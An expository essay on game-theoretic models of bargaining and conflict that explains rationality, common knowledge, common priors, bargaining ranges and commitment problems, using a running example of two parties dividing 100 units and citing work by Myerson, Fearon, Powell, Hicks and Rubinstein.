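# Rational and Intelligent Agents in Models of Bargaining and Conflict: What the Definitions Assume and When They Allow Wasteful Fights

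## What does it mean to call an agent rational and intelligent?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on the choices of everyone involved. Economists and political scientists use it to study bargaining, strikes, lawsuits and wars, and most of their models describe the parties as rational and intelligent. These words have technical meanings that don't require the parties to be wise, kind or inclined toward peace.

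In practice, calling agents "rational" and "intelligent" often implies other assumptions, such as that the parties agree about the odds or that each correctly expects what the other will do. These assumptions matter for the old question of how two capable parties can end up in a fight that leaves both worse off than a deal would have, because some of them together rule out a given fight that becomes possible when one is dropped.

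Suppose Anna and Bruno both claim the same 100 units of something divisible. They could be two heirs, the heads of a firm and a union, or two rulers. If they don't agree on a division, they fight. Each has an even chance of winning all 100 units, and each loses 20 units in the fighting, whoever wins. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 units to each of them on average.

### Rationality

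A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much she wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average over an action's possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities she gives them. If p(s) is her probability for a state of the world s, and u(a, s) is her utility from action a in that state, she picks the action with the largest sum of p(s) × u(a, s) over all states. For example, if Anna cares only about her own units, is neutral about risk, and expects 30 units on average from a fight, she prefers any settlement above 30 to a fight, and a fight to any settlement below 30.

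The argument for this definition is that a rational agent's preferences should be consistent. Someone who prefers peace to a truce, and a truce to war, should prefer peace to war. Someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. An agent whose choices obey a short list of such axioms behaves as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. In his 1992 essay *Value of Game Theory*, the economist Roger Myerson finds this derivation compelling, though he grants that people in experiments often violate the axioms. He replies that critics need another disciplined account of behaviour to replace them. An account based on stimulus and response, for instance, would be little help in predicting how bids change when an auctioneer changes the payment rule, because the stimulus barely changes when the bidder sits at the same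 typewriter with much the same sheet of paper.

The axioms do not restrict what an agent wants. Giacomo Bonanno (2015), in an open-access textbook, illustrates this with a television game in which two contestants secretly choose to "split" or "steal" $100,000. If both split, each gets half; if only one steals, that contestant gets everything; if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never leaves a contestant with less money and sometimes leaves her with more, but this makes it the rational choice only if she is selfish and greedy, a condition that Bonanno says even game theorists sometimes forget. A contestant who likes an equal division best, and would rather her rival get the money than nobody, does better by splitting, whatever her rival does.

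Preferences can just as well run the other way. Suppose that Anna is spiteful and counts every unit that Bruno ends up with as half a unit lost to herself. A fight is then worth 30 − 15 = 15 to her, and a settlement that gives her x is worth x − (100 − x)/2, which reaches 15 only when x is about 43. Spite has raised her minimum from 30 to 43. Or suppose that she likes risk, so that ending up with x units has a utility of (x + 20)². A fight leaves her with 80 or with −20, for an average utility of 5,000, and she now wants at least 51 to settle. If Bruno shares her taste, no division can satisfy both. (They would still both rather toss a coin for the 100 than fight over it, since the coin spares them the losses.)

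In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a 2022 essay about artificial general intelligence (AI systems with roughly the full range of human abilities), Jesse Clifton calls such preferences conflict-prone. His extreme case is an agent that behaves as though it were minimising someone else's utility. Such an agent may not consider itself worse off for fighting, and then no outcome exists that both sides prefer to the fight. Clifton thinks the extreme cases are quite unlikely and worries more about the milder ones, because they shrink the set of deals that everyone prefers to fighting.

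A rational agent may also be wrong. If Anna is convinced that she would win nine times out of ten, she values a fight at 70 and is rational to turn down an offer of 60, even if she overestimates her chances. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, define a rational player as one whose action maximises expected utility given the beliefs she actually has.

Theorists also disagree about how she should compute the expectation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose the players reason exactly alike. A player who follows evidential decision theory treats her own choice as evidence about the other's and so cooperates, while one who follows causal decision theory counts only the effects of her choice and so defects. Dekel and Gul reject the argument for cooperating.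 They argue that "the two will act alike" is a conclusion about how rational players behave, so a player who considers behaving differently can't go on assuming it. Clifton expects the choice of decision theory to affect how often agents fight, but not the list of possible causes of fighting.

### Intelligence and common knowledge

Myerson calls players intelligent when each of them knows at least as much about the game as the social scientist who is studying it. That sounds like a modest courtesy. He derives from it something much stronger, namely that the players have common knowledge of the entire model:

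1. An analyst writes down a model of the dispute: who the players are, what they can do and how much they value each outcome. She takes it to be an appropriate model.
2. Intelligent players know whatever she knows, so each of them knows the model.
3. The analyst can follow step 2 herself. She now knows one thing more, which is that every player knows the model.
4. The players have to keep up with her. So every player knows that every player knows the model.
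5. She can follow step 4 too, which puts the players another step behind, and they must catch up again. This never ends.

If the chain stopped anywhere, the analyst would know something that the players did not, which the definition rules out. The same reasoning applies to her assumption that the players are rational. Because she holds it, they all know it, so they also know that they all know it, and so on.

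Myerson offers this as a rule for people who build models, not as a finding about human beings. He writes that inconsistency and ignorance are common, but he worries that a social scientist who may appeal to them freely can explain almost anything. He therefore thinks she should first find out how much she can explain without them.

A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who have each heard that their instructor will be late. Each may believe that nobody else has heard. Once one of them says it aloud in class, it becomes common knowledge.

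The upper layers can change what people do. In a puzzle retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see every face except her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons that if the other had seen only clean faces, she would have wiped her own at once, so the other must have seen a second messy face, which must be her own. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Without the announcement they might never have done so, even though both already knew that someone was messy.

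A formal definition of knowledge starts with a list of every state the world might be in. In each state, a player considers some set of states possible, and she knows a fact if it holds in all of them. A fact is common knowledge if it is true, all the players know it, all of them know that they all know it, and so on without end. Dekel and Gul use this framework to show why a partial description of what people know is not enough. Suppose that Bruno knows how much he would lose in a fight and Anna doesn't. That description fits a model in which Bruno is certain that Anna doesn't know, but it fits equally well a model in which he wonders whether she has found out. The two models can lead to different behaviour, so the analyst has to specify what the players believe about each other's knowledge at every level. Dekel and Gul add that unless the players have common knowledge of the model itself,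 it is unclear what "rationality is common knowledge" could mean.

### How intelligent players can have secrets

Players who know everything that the analyst knows can still hide things from each other, because the analyst need not know everything. Suppose that Bruno's loss from a fight is either 20 or 5 and that only he knows which. The analyst writes both values into her model, each with a probability of one half, and leaves the true value open because she doesn't know it. Anna then knows exactly as much as the analyst and Bruno knows more, so both satisfy the definition.

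John Harsanyi introduced this device in a series of papers in 1967 and 1968. He called what a player knows privately her type. Here Bruno has two possible types, one that expects 30 from a fight and one that expects 45. A type also includes the player's beliefs about other people, so Bruno's type could include how likely he thinks it is that Anna has been spying on him. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that an analyst can in principle always make the sets of types large enough to represent all the relevant uncertainty that players have about one another. But Myerson notes that the model then quickly becomes very complicated.

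Players have a common prior if all their beliefs come from a single probability distribution over everyone's types, updated on each player's own information. Suppose a coin toss determined whether Bruno's loss is high. He and Anna both know the coin was fair, but only Bruno saw it land. Anna gives the high loss a probability of one half, and Bruno gives it zero or one. Their beliefs differ only because Bruno saw the result, so they have a common prior. If Anna believed the coin was fair and Bruno believed it was loaded, they would have no common prior.

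Players can be intelligent without sharing a common prior. An analyst can write a model in which Anna and Bruno start from different odds and both know it. Whether a common prior is reasonable seems to depend on the history of the situation. Dekel and Gul describe two firms that each take one soil sample from land that may hold oil. Both know from published experiments how likely oil is and what samples to expect, so they start from the same beliefs. Two governments with long-standing views of each other have no such shared starting point. For them, Harsanyi's method gives the analyst each player's present beliefs and a model she can treat as common knowledge, but no prior. Dekel and Gul conclude that the common prior is a questionable assumption in such cases, though economists often make it.

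### What the players expect of each other

A player can know the game without knowing what the other player will do in it. Suppose Anna and Bruno name their demands at the same time in the earlier version, where Bruno's loss is 20 and both know it. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets their demand. If they add up to more, the two fight and get 30 each on average.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. Here it is an equilibrium for Anna to demand 60 and Bruno 40, because either player would set off a fight by asking for more and would get less by asking for less. An even split is also an equilibrium. So is the pair in which both demand 100, even though it leads to a fight, because a player facing a demand of 100 can avoid the fight only by asking for nothing. Games with several equilibria are common, and Myerson counts them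 among the limits of the theory. Anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium can make them expect it and therefore play it, and which one they notice may depend on culture.

With private information, the same condition must hold for every type, given that type's beliefs, and game theorists call the result a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Suppose Anna makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and Bruno's loss is equally likely to be 20 or 5. If she offers 30, he accepts when his loss is 20, leaving her 70, and fights when it is 5, so she averages 50. If she offers 45, he accepts in either case and she keeps 55. In equilibrium, she therefore offers 45.

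A strategy is rationalizable if a rational player could choose it while the game and everyone's rationality are common knowledge. This is a weaker requirement than equilibrium because players don't have to guess correctly what others will do. In the game of simultaneous demands, Anna may ask for 60 because she expects Bruno to ask for 40, while Bruno asks for 60 because he expects her to ask for 40. Both expectations are reasonable, since 40 is the best reply to 60, but the result is a fight. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce showed in 1984 that the rationalizable strategies can be found by removing every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do, then repeating with what is left. In this game the procedure removes only a demand of zero, so every other demand, up to the whole 100, is rationalizable.

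### Inefficient conflict

Clifton defines costly conflict as an inefficient outcome, meaning that there is another outcome that all the parties prefer. The fight between Anna and Bruno is an example. If Anna wins, she ends up with 80 and Bruno with −20. Both would have done better with a division of 90 to her and 10 to him.

When players have private information, whether an outcome counts as efficient can depend on when it is assessed. Ex ante efficiency applies before anyone has learnt her type, interim efficiency applies when each player knows only her own type, and ex post efficiency applies when all types are known. Suppose two players are dividing 100 units, and a coin toss determines which of them values each unit at 2 and which values it at 1. An even split is ex post efficient however the coin lands, because neither player can gain except at the other's expense. But before the toss,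 both would rather promise all 100 units to whoever turns out to value them more, since that promise is worth 100 to each on average and the even split is worth only 75. Once they have seen the coin, the player who values the units less will no longer agree to this.

Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) give the general reason in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*. An outcome is ex ante efficient only if it maximizes the same weighted sum of the players' payoffs in every state of the world. For ex post efficiency, the weights may change from state to state, as they do in the even split. Every ex ante efficient outcome is therefore also ex post efficient, but the converse need not hold.

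A fight that is wasteful ex post is also wasteful from the earlier standpoints, because replacing it with the better settlement in that one case raises everyone's average payoff. But people may not reveal the information that the better settlement requires. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, therefore distinguish six concepts of efficiency, according to the stage at which one judges and whether one takes the players' incentives into account.

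Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* gives an example of how much incentives can matter. A seller alone knows whether his stock is good or bad. Good stock is worth $40 a unit to him and $50 to the buyer. Under one arrangement, a seller with bad stock sells all of it at $30, and a seller with good stock sells a third of it at $50 and keeps the rest. Once the quality is known, this is wasteful, because both would gain from trading the remaining two-thirds. But if a seller could sell all his good stock at $50, a seller with bad stock would claim that his was good. No arrangement that gives the seller a reason to be honest does better for everyone, so the waste can't be removed without making someone worse off. Strikes and wars may sometimes be wasteful for the same reason.

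Dekel and Gul extend their doubts about priors to these definitions of efficiency. Ex ante efficiency needs a prior, so it makes little sense where no real earlier stage existed. They suspect that interim and ex post efficiency have a related problem, but admit they could not turn this suspicion into an argument.

### Two ways to use the words

For Myerson, a rational and intelligent player maximises expected utility and knows what the analyst knows. Clifton uses the same phrase but requires only that the player maximise expected utility.

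To see the difference, suppose that Anna again makes the only offer and that Bruno would lose 20 in a fight. She wrongly believes he would lose 60, which would make fighting worth −10 to him, so she offers him 5. He refuses, because fighting is actually worth 30 to him, and they fight. Both have maximised expected utility, so on Clifton's usage two rational and intelligent agents have had a wasteful fight. That could not happen on Myerson's usage, because an intelligent Anna would know what Bruno stands to lose and that he is rational, so she would offer him 30 or slightly more and keep about 70.

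The thinner version thus drops knowledge of the game, knowledge of the other side's rationality, and all the layers above. Neither version includes equilibrium, which is a separate assumption. Anna and Bruno can both demand 60 and fight while meeting every one of Myerson's conditions. James Fearon's 1995 article on rationalist explanations for war is the usual starting point in international relations. Clifton points out that Fearon makes a stronger assumption, that the parties will coordinate on an efficient equilibrium whenever there is one, which is why miscoordination appears in Clifton's list of causes but not in Fearon's.

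A result showing that agents can fight is more informative when the definition requires them to be fully informed and to reason without limit about each other. Such a result is also harder to establish, whereas it is fairly easy to show that agents in the thin sense can fight, since ignorance alone can lead them to do so.

### The assumptions in order

The table lists the assumptions about the parties' minds from weakest to strongest, the order in which analysts usually add them. The last column gives a fight over the 100 units that can still happen when the row's assumption and all those above it hold.

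| Assumption | What it adds | A fight that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximisation | Each party acts on her own preferences and beliefs, whatever they are | Anna offers 5 because she is badly wrong about Bruno's losses |
| Mutual knowledge of the game | Each party knows the rules, the payoffs and the odds of each type | Anna offers 5 because she thinks that Bruno will panic and accept anything |
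| Common knowledge of the game and of rationality | No party has doubts about these at any layer | Both demand 60, each expecting the other to ask for 40 |
| Common prior over types | Beliefs about types differ only through information | The same clash at 60 and 60 |
| Equilibrium play | Each party correctly expects the other's strategy | Both demand 100 |
| Selection of an efficient equilibrium | The parties avoid an equilibrium if another would suit them all better | None here; fights remain only in games where every equilibrium is wasteful |

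The table's order follows custom more than strict logic. Two people could settle into an equilibrium out of habit, without any common knowledge. And if the common prior covers the players' strategies as well as their types, it has a larger effect than the table indicates, because it limits how far their expectations about each other's play can diverge.

Models make separate assumptions about what the parties can do, such as sign binding contracts or prove what they know. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help to harvest it. The one whose corn ripens later sees that her neighbour will have no reason to return the favour once she has helped him, so neither helps the other and part of both crops rots. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses, both farmers are rational and know the game. A binding contract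 would save the harvest, but greater intelligence would not. Intelligence also doesn't give the parties the ability to prove their claims. If Bruno would lose only 5 from a fight, he would want to tell Anna so, but he would tell her the same if he would lose 20, so she has no reason to believe him without evidence.

Even a modest ability to coordinate can raise players' payoffs without making them more rational or intelligent. Myerson works through a two-player game whose best even-handed outcome gives each player 4, but this is not an equilibrium because either player could get 5 by deviating. In the equilibrium where they randomise independently, they average 2.5 each. If they can both watch the same coin toss and act on it, they can average 3. A mediator who privately tells each player what to do can raise that to 3.33, but they would need a binding agreement to get 4 each.

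## Why is a fight between such agents a puzzle?

Economists first met this puzzle in strikes. A strike costs the firm its output and the workers their wages, and it usually ends in a contract that the two sides could have signed before it began. In *The Theory of Wages*, John Hicks (1932) described how each side weighs a strike against a wage. The highest wage an employer would pay to avoid a strike rises with the length of strike he expects. For any wage, there is a longest time that the workers would stay out rather than accept less. Together, these two schedules determine the highest wage that a skilful union negotiator can get. If the union asks for more, the employer refuses, because he expects the workers to give in before the strike has cost him as much as the rise would. If it asks for less, he readily agrees, and the workers get less than they could have.

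Two sides that can both work out the schedules can agree on the wage without a strike. Hicks concluded that most strikes come from "faulty negotiation", typically because the two sides have different estimates of how long the workers will hold out. He wrote that "adequate knowledge will always make a settlement possible", and he thought an arbitrator could almost always find terms that were better for both sides than a strike, even after talks had deadlocked. Striking first and settling later generally hurts the union, because two weeks without pay leave the workers less able to last another five, and the employer will pay only to avoid the rest of the strike.

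He allowed some exceptions. A union that never strikes may forget how to, so able leaders will call a strike now and then to keep their threat believable. Even such a strike is a little puzzling, because the employer could in principle pay the union not to strike, and the two could split what they saved by avoiding the stoppage.

The economist John Kennan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007), argued that if a theory predicts when a strike will happen and how it will end, the parties can agree to that ending in advance and avoid the strike. This is especially awkward for theorists if the parties are intelligent in Myerson's sense, since they know whatever the theorist knows. A theory of strikes between such parties has to explain what stops them from agreeing in advance.

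### War and the bargaining range

In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell likens the "inefficiency puzzle" of war to Hicks's paradox about strikes. Before the 1990s, many scholars of war saw little puzzle. They thought that leaders had wanted most wars because they judged the likely gains worth the costs, and that only the unwanted wars needed a special explanation.

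Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, objected that however a war ends, both sides would have done better to reach the same result without the losses from fighting. That holds even if those losses are small and one side comes out well ahead. He made a similar objection to the idea, associated with Kenneth Waltz, that wars happen because no world government exists to prevent them. The absence of a government leaves states free to fight, but it doesn't explain why they would choose to if they lose something by fighting.

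His argument uses a simple model in which states A and B dispute a territory of size 1. A receives a share x and B receives 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability p. War also imposes losses of c_A on A and c_B on B, measured in the same units as the territory. Suppose for now that both states are neutral about risk.

- A expects p − c_A from war, so it prefers any settlement in which x is more than p − c_A.
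- B expects 1 − p − c_B from war, so it prefers any settlement in which 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B. Rearranged, this says that x must be less than p + c_B.

Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs (unless it runs past 0 or 1, where the territory ends), so it exists even if only one side would suffer from fighting. The costs are measured relative to what is at stake, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have large costs and a wide range, even if a war would do neither much damage.

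The dispute between Anna and Bruno is Fearon's example with units instead of dollars. With p at one half and each side's cost at a fifth of the prize, the range is 30 to 70. If Anna gets 60 and Bruno gets 40, each gets more than the 30 that a fight would give them on average.

The odds and the costs need not be equal. In a lecture on the *Causes of War*, Slantchev (2005) takes a territory worth $10 billion that A would win with a probability of 65 per cent, at a cost of $2 billion to A and $1 billion to B. War is then worth $4.5 billion to A and $2.5 billion to B. Both can do better by settling, even though both can expect to profit from war and people are inclined to call such a war rational. Their minimum demands add up to only $7 billion, so a settlement leaves them the other $3 billion, the combined cost of the war, to share. Splitting that surplus evenly gives A $6 billion and B $4 billion,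 and A gets more because it would probably have won.

War still requires both sides to fight, as Slantchev points out, since either side can always capitulate. Anna and Bruno would both rather fight than hand over all 100 units. The puzzle is why they would fight rather than split the units, and their unwillingness to capitulate doesn't explain that.

The result depends on some assumptions. Fearon assumes that both sides recognise a single true value of p (whether rational agents can disagree about the odds is a large, separate question). He also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, that they can divide the prize as finely as they please, and that they keep whatever they agree to. Changing some of these assumptions can shrink or eliminate the range, but the fight can still be just as wasteful.

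### Bargainers who like risk

Risk aversion only makes peace easier. Suppose Anna's utility is the square root of her share of the prize, so the whole prize is worth 1 to her and a quarter of it is worth one half. A fight at even odds gives her an average utility of one half before any costs, so she would accept 25 units instead of fighting, even if fighting cost her nothing. If Bruno has the same utility function, both of them prefer any split that gives each more than 25 units to a fight. More generally, someone who is risk-averse or risk-neutral likes a guaranteed share p of the prize at least as much as a gamble that pays p on average. Both sides therefore prefer the division that matches the odds to war whenever war costs them anything.

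A taste for risk can close the range. Let each of them now have a utility of (share/100)², and let a fight cost each of them 0.2 in utility. Winning everything is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so a fight is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. To get 0.3 from a certain share, Anna needs 100 × √0.3, or about 54.8 units, and Bruno needs the same. They would need almost 110 units between them. An even split gives each of them a utility of only 0.25. (A nastier fight would bring the range back. If the cost were 0.3, each would settle for about 44.7.)

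Fearon doubted that a taste for risk explains many wars. A leader who likes to gamble on war resembles a compulsive gambler and would keep betting until he lost his state and his regime. Fearon thought Hitler might have been such a leader.

A better answer, which works however much the parties like risk, is that they could hold a lottery instead of fighting. As before, Anna and Bruno would both rather toss a coin for the 100 units, which gives each of them a utility of 0.5, than fight, which gives each of them 0.3. Powell (2006) makes the general argument in *War as a Commitment Problem*. War is itself a lottery, but it also brings losses from the fighting, so both parties would prefer a lottery with the same odds and without those losses. Powell developed the argument for prizes that can't be divided, and thanks Fearon for pointing out that it also covers risk-seekers.

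The puzzle seems to extend to some people who do not maximise expected utility. *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) describes a model by Yang in which people put extra weight on the chance of a good outcome, so they can prefer a strike to a certain bargain even when everyone agrees on the odds. Such people should still prefer a costless lottery with the same odds to the strike.

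### A prize that cannot be divided

Suppose the 100 units are the value of a crown that only one person can wear. If Anna gets it, Bruno gets nothing, so he would rather fight for an expected 30. Anna would likewise rather fight than let Bruno have it. Awarding the crown outright to either of them therefore falls outside the bargaining range.

Slantchev gives a version of the example in which all the value of the $10 billion territory comes from an oil well worth $8 billion and a river worth $2 billion. A needs at least $4.5 billion to keep the peace and B needs $2.5 billion, so whichever of them gets only the river will fight. They could avoid a fight by setting up a joint oil company in which B owns a tenth, which would give A $7.2 billion and B, with the river, $2.8 billion. Or A could take the well, leave B the river and pay B $1 billion.

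Fearon considered indivisibility a logically possible but weak explanation of war, for this sort of reason. Most disputes involve several issues that negotiators can trade off against one another, and rulers have often bought and sold territory. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. When only two outcomes are possible, the parties can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts among their families. Fearon accepted that it would have been absurd in 1870 to suggest that two rival princes take turns on the Spanish throne. But it was absurd because of conventions and domestic politics, and nothing about a throne itself prevents two people from holding it in alternate years.

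Powell denies that indivisibility is a separate explanation. If Anna and Bruno toss a coin for the crown, each expects 50, compared with 30 from fighting, so there is an agreement that both prefer to a fight. But if Bruno loses the toss, he gets nothing by accepting the result and still expects 30 from fighting, so he has reason to fight. The same is true of Anna if she loses. Both can foresee this, so the toss cannot settle the dispute unless something binds the loser to accept the result.

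An ordinary division avoids this weakness, at least in such a simple setting. If Bruno holds 40 of the 100 units and fights for all of them, he puts his 40 at risk and expects to end up with 30. Cash payments are less secure. If Anna took the crown and paid Bruno 50, he could keep the money and still go to war for the crown.

Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute. Two firms that roughly know their chances in court both gain from using a cheaper arbitrator if the decision is binding. If the loser can still go to court, the arbitrator only adds an expense. Powell therefore treats both indivisible prizes and risk-seeking as commitment problems, in which a better deal exists but one side would later have reason to break it. Clifton makes the same point about two countries that might draw lots for a holy site, but in his full list of causes he includes indivisible prizes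 separately for cases where the parties have no way to randomise.

### When the fight is not wasteful to the fighters

In the cases so far, the parties themselves would have preferred something else. Spite, which has already raised Anna's minimum from 30 to 43, can change this if it is strong enough on both sides. Suppose that she and Bruno each subtract s times the other's payoff from their own. A fight leaves each with 30 on average, which Anna now values at 30 − 30s. A settlement that gives her x is worth x − s(100 − x). She prefers to settle only if x is greater than

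(30 + 70s) / (1 + s).

The earlier minimum of 43 is for s = 0.5. When s is 0.9, the minimum rises to about 49, and the range shrinks to the divisions between 49 and 51. When s is 1, each of them needs 50, so only the even split remains. The range shrinks because a fight takes 20 units from Anna but also takes 20 from Bruno, and she counts his loss as a gain of 20 × s. Her net loss from fighting is therefore 20 × (1 − s), which is zero when s is 1.

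When s is 1, Anna and Bruno each care only about the gap between them, so anything that makes one better off makes the other worse off by exactly the same amount. No lottery or other outcome is therefore better for both of them than the fight. Although the fight destroys 40 units and may well appall a third party, it is not inefficient by the definition of inefficient conflict.

If s is past that point, say at 2, no division of the 100 units satisfies both agents. But both would rather destroy the whole prize than fight. Destroying it is worth 0 to each of them, while a fight is worth −30 because it leaves the rival with 30 on average. So they would consider the fight a waste only if they could destroy the prize instead.

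Spite is less dangerous when only one side has it. If Bruno has no spite, he accepts anything above 30, so there is room for a deal as long as Anna's minimum is below 70. Her spite raises her minimum, which rules out the divisions that would have been worst for her, but the minimum stays below 70 however large s gets. She insists on the full 70, leaving no room for a deal, only in Clifton's extreme case, where she wants nothing except to minimise Bruno's payoff.

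People might also enjoy fighting. Fearon sets aside states that value war "as a consumption good", and Slantchev does too, because people have found war abhorrent in just about every case he can think of. If fighting gave Anna and Bruno a pleasure worth 20 units each, it would cancel their losses exactly, and there would be no range of deals that both prefer to fighting. A benefit from the fight itself is more plausible for strikes. Chun and colleagues build a model in which workers get a psychological payoff from identifying with their union, and a strike can increase the number of workers who do. Counting only lost wages would overstate the workers' losses from such a strike.

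Clifton adds a case he calls unforgivingness, in which an agent would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything other than her preferred settlement. If Anna and Bruno each feel this way about getting 60, they will fight, and offering either of them 50 won't prevent it.

Another complication is that peace may cost something. The bargaining range is defined by comparing war with a peace that costs nothing, but Powell notes that states may have to keep paying for armies to deter each other, and that this can cost more in the long run than trying to eliminate the threat. If Anna and Bruno must each spend 25 units on guards for as long as the dispute lasts, peace leaves them 50 units to share. A fight that settled the dispute for good would leave them 60. Both would rather fight than keep the guards, so the fight is efficient compared with an armed peace. It is still wasteful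 compared with dismissing the guards and sharing all 100 units, which both would prefer. Slantchev finds that debt can have a similar effect when states borrow to arm themselves. Having to repay it can make peace so unattractive that no bargaining range remains, and states may borrow even though they know this.

### Disputes inside each side

Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. He says in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate but cumbersome name for his subject. The restriction excludes wars that occur because rulers enjoy the benefits while their soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, a cause that Fearon considers very important in practice. He defends the restriction by arguing that nobody can tell how much such causes matter without first working out what unitary, rational states would do.

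An example shows how much this restriction can leave out. Suppose Anna and Bruno are rulers, and each ruler's subjects bear 18 of the 20 units their country would lose in a war. A ruler who keeps all the winnings then values a war at 50 − 2 = 48, and the range of splits both rulers would accept shrinks from 30–70 to 48–52. If a war also brings each ruler popularity worth 5 units, win or lose, each values it at 53, and no split will satisfy both. Fighting is then efficient if only the rulers' payoffs are counted, but their subjects, who had no part in the bargaining, lose 36 units.

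But those people could pay their ruler not to fight. A ruler gains only 3 units by fighting instead of taking an even split, while her subjects lose 18, so everyone in the country would be better off if they paid her 4 units to stay at home. If they don't, we have the original puzzle again, this time within the country, and need to explain why they didn't make the deal. Perhaps they can't raise the money, or can't trust her to stay at home after she has been paid. Powell describes a case of this kind, in which domestic factions can't commit to a division of what their country has, and this leads to fighting that would not occur if each state were a single actor.

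Hicks saw the same difficulty in unions. Leaders may be sure they have the best terms available and still fail to convince their members. He thought leaders entered a large share of strikes against their will. Regular contact with employers could make this worse, because members would begin to suspect that their leaders had become too friendly with the other side.

In 1969, Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson turned this idea into a model, which Chun and colleagues summarise. The union members expect a bigger pay rise than the firm will give. A leader who signs for less risks a revolt, so she lets them strike, and after some weeks without wages they lower their expectations enough for her to sign. The model correctly predicted that strikes would be rarer when unemployment was high. Chun and colleagues consider it an inadequate solution to the puzzle, because only the firm chooses optimally.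 The union reduces its demands by a fixed rule as the strike goes on, and the model does not explain why rational members would have to lose wages before accepting what their leader already knew.

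## Can agents with no secrets still fight?

Players have complete information when the whole game, including everyone's payoffs, is common knowledge among them. Suppose Anna and Bruno have complete information and play an equilibrium, so neither has a secret and neither misjudges what the other will do. In the best-known model of bargaining, they settle immediately.

### Rubinstein's bargaining game

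In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The other player can accept the proposal, which ends the game, or refuse it and make a counterproposal in the next round. There is no limit on the number of rounds. In the version used here, disagreement harms the players only through delay. Anna proposes first, and both players value a unit received one round later as much as 0.9 units received now.

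A version with a fixed number of rounds shows how the reasoning works. With two rounds, Bruno makes the last offer and can keep all 100 units, because Anna's only alternative is nothing. Those 100 units are worth 90 to him in the first round, so Anna has to offer him 90 and keeps 10. With three rounds, Anna makes the last offer, so Bruno has to offer her 90 in round two and keeps 10. That 10 is worth 9 to him in round one, so she offers him 9 and keeps 91. As the number of rounds grows, her share swings up and down by less and less and approaches 52.6.

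Without a last round, we can't solve the game by reasoning backward from the end. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, still proves that only one outcome is possible. The proof uses the highest and lowest amounts, H and L, that a proposer could get in any equilibrium.

- By refusing, the responder can get at most H in the next round, which is worth 0.9H now. He therefore accepts anything above 0.9H, so L is at least 100 − 0.9H.
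- By refusing, he can also be sure of at least L in the next round. He therefore rejects anything below 0.9L, so H is at most 100 − 0.9L.

Together these imply that H − L is at most 0.9 × (H − L), which is possible only if H and L are equal. The proposer then gets 100/1.9, or 52.6 units, and the responder accepts the other 47.4 immediately. If the players' discount factors are d₁ and d₂, the first proposer's share is (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). Players get more when they are more patient. If Bruno's factor were 0.95 and Anna's stayed at 0.9, she would get only about 34.5 units.

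"Equilibrium" here means subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies are best replies to each other from every point in the game onward, including points the players never reach. This requirement rules out empty threats. Anna might threaten to refuse anything less than 100 forever, and if Bruno believed her, he could do no better than give in. But she would accept 95 if he offered it, because even 100 in the next round is worth only 90 to her now.

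The argument assumes a lot of common knowledge, and each extra round adds a layer to it. In the three-round version, Anna must know that Bruno will accept any offer in the last round. Bruno must know that she knows this, or he would see no need to give her 90 in round two. Anna must also know that he knows that she knows it, or she couldn't be sure he would settle for 9 in round one.

Rubinstein's players agree at once even when the terms are harsh. If each round of delay takes one unit from Anna and two from Bruno, instead of shrinking the pie, Anna gets all 100 units. But neither player in the model can go back on an agreement, or do anything except wait while they disagree. If either restriction is removed, the players can end up fighting.

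### The temptation to strike first

Suppose Anna and Bruno have agreed on 50 units each, but either can still attack. As before, each is equally likely to win an open fight, and a fight costs each of them 20. A surprise attack gives the attacker an 80 per cent chance of winning, so the attacker expects 80 − 20 = 60 and the victim expects 20 − 20 = 0. In the table, Anna's payoff comes first.

| | Bruno keeps the peace | Bruno attacks |
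|---|---|---|
| Anna keeps the peace | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| Anna attacks | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which they end up with 30 each instead of 50. A different division wouldn't help, because each needs 60 to give up the chance of a surprise attack and there are only 100 units.

Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. In Fearon's notation, A wins with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if B does, and no division is safe when p_f − p_s exceeds the two sides' combined costs. Here the difference is 0.6 and the costs total 0.4. If surprise added only 10 percentage points to the attacker's chances, each side would need at least 40 units to keep the peace, and any division between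 40 and 60 would hold.

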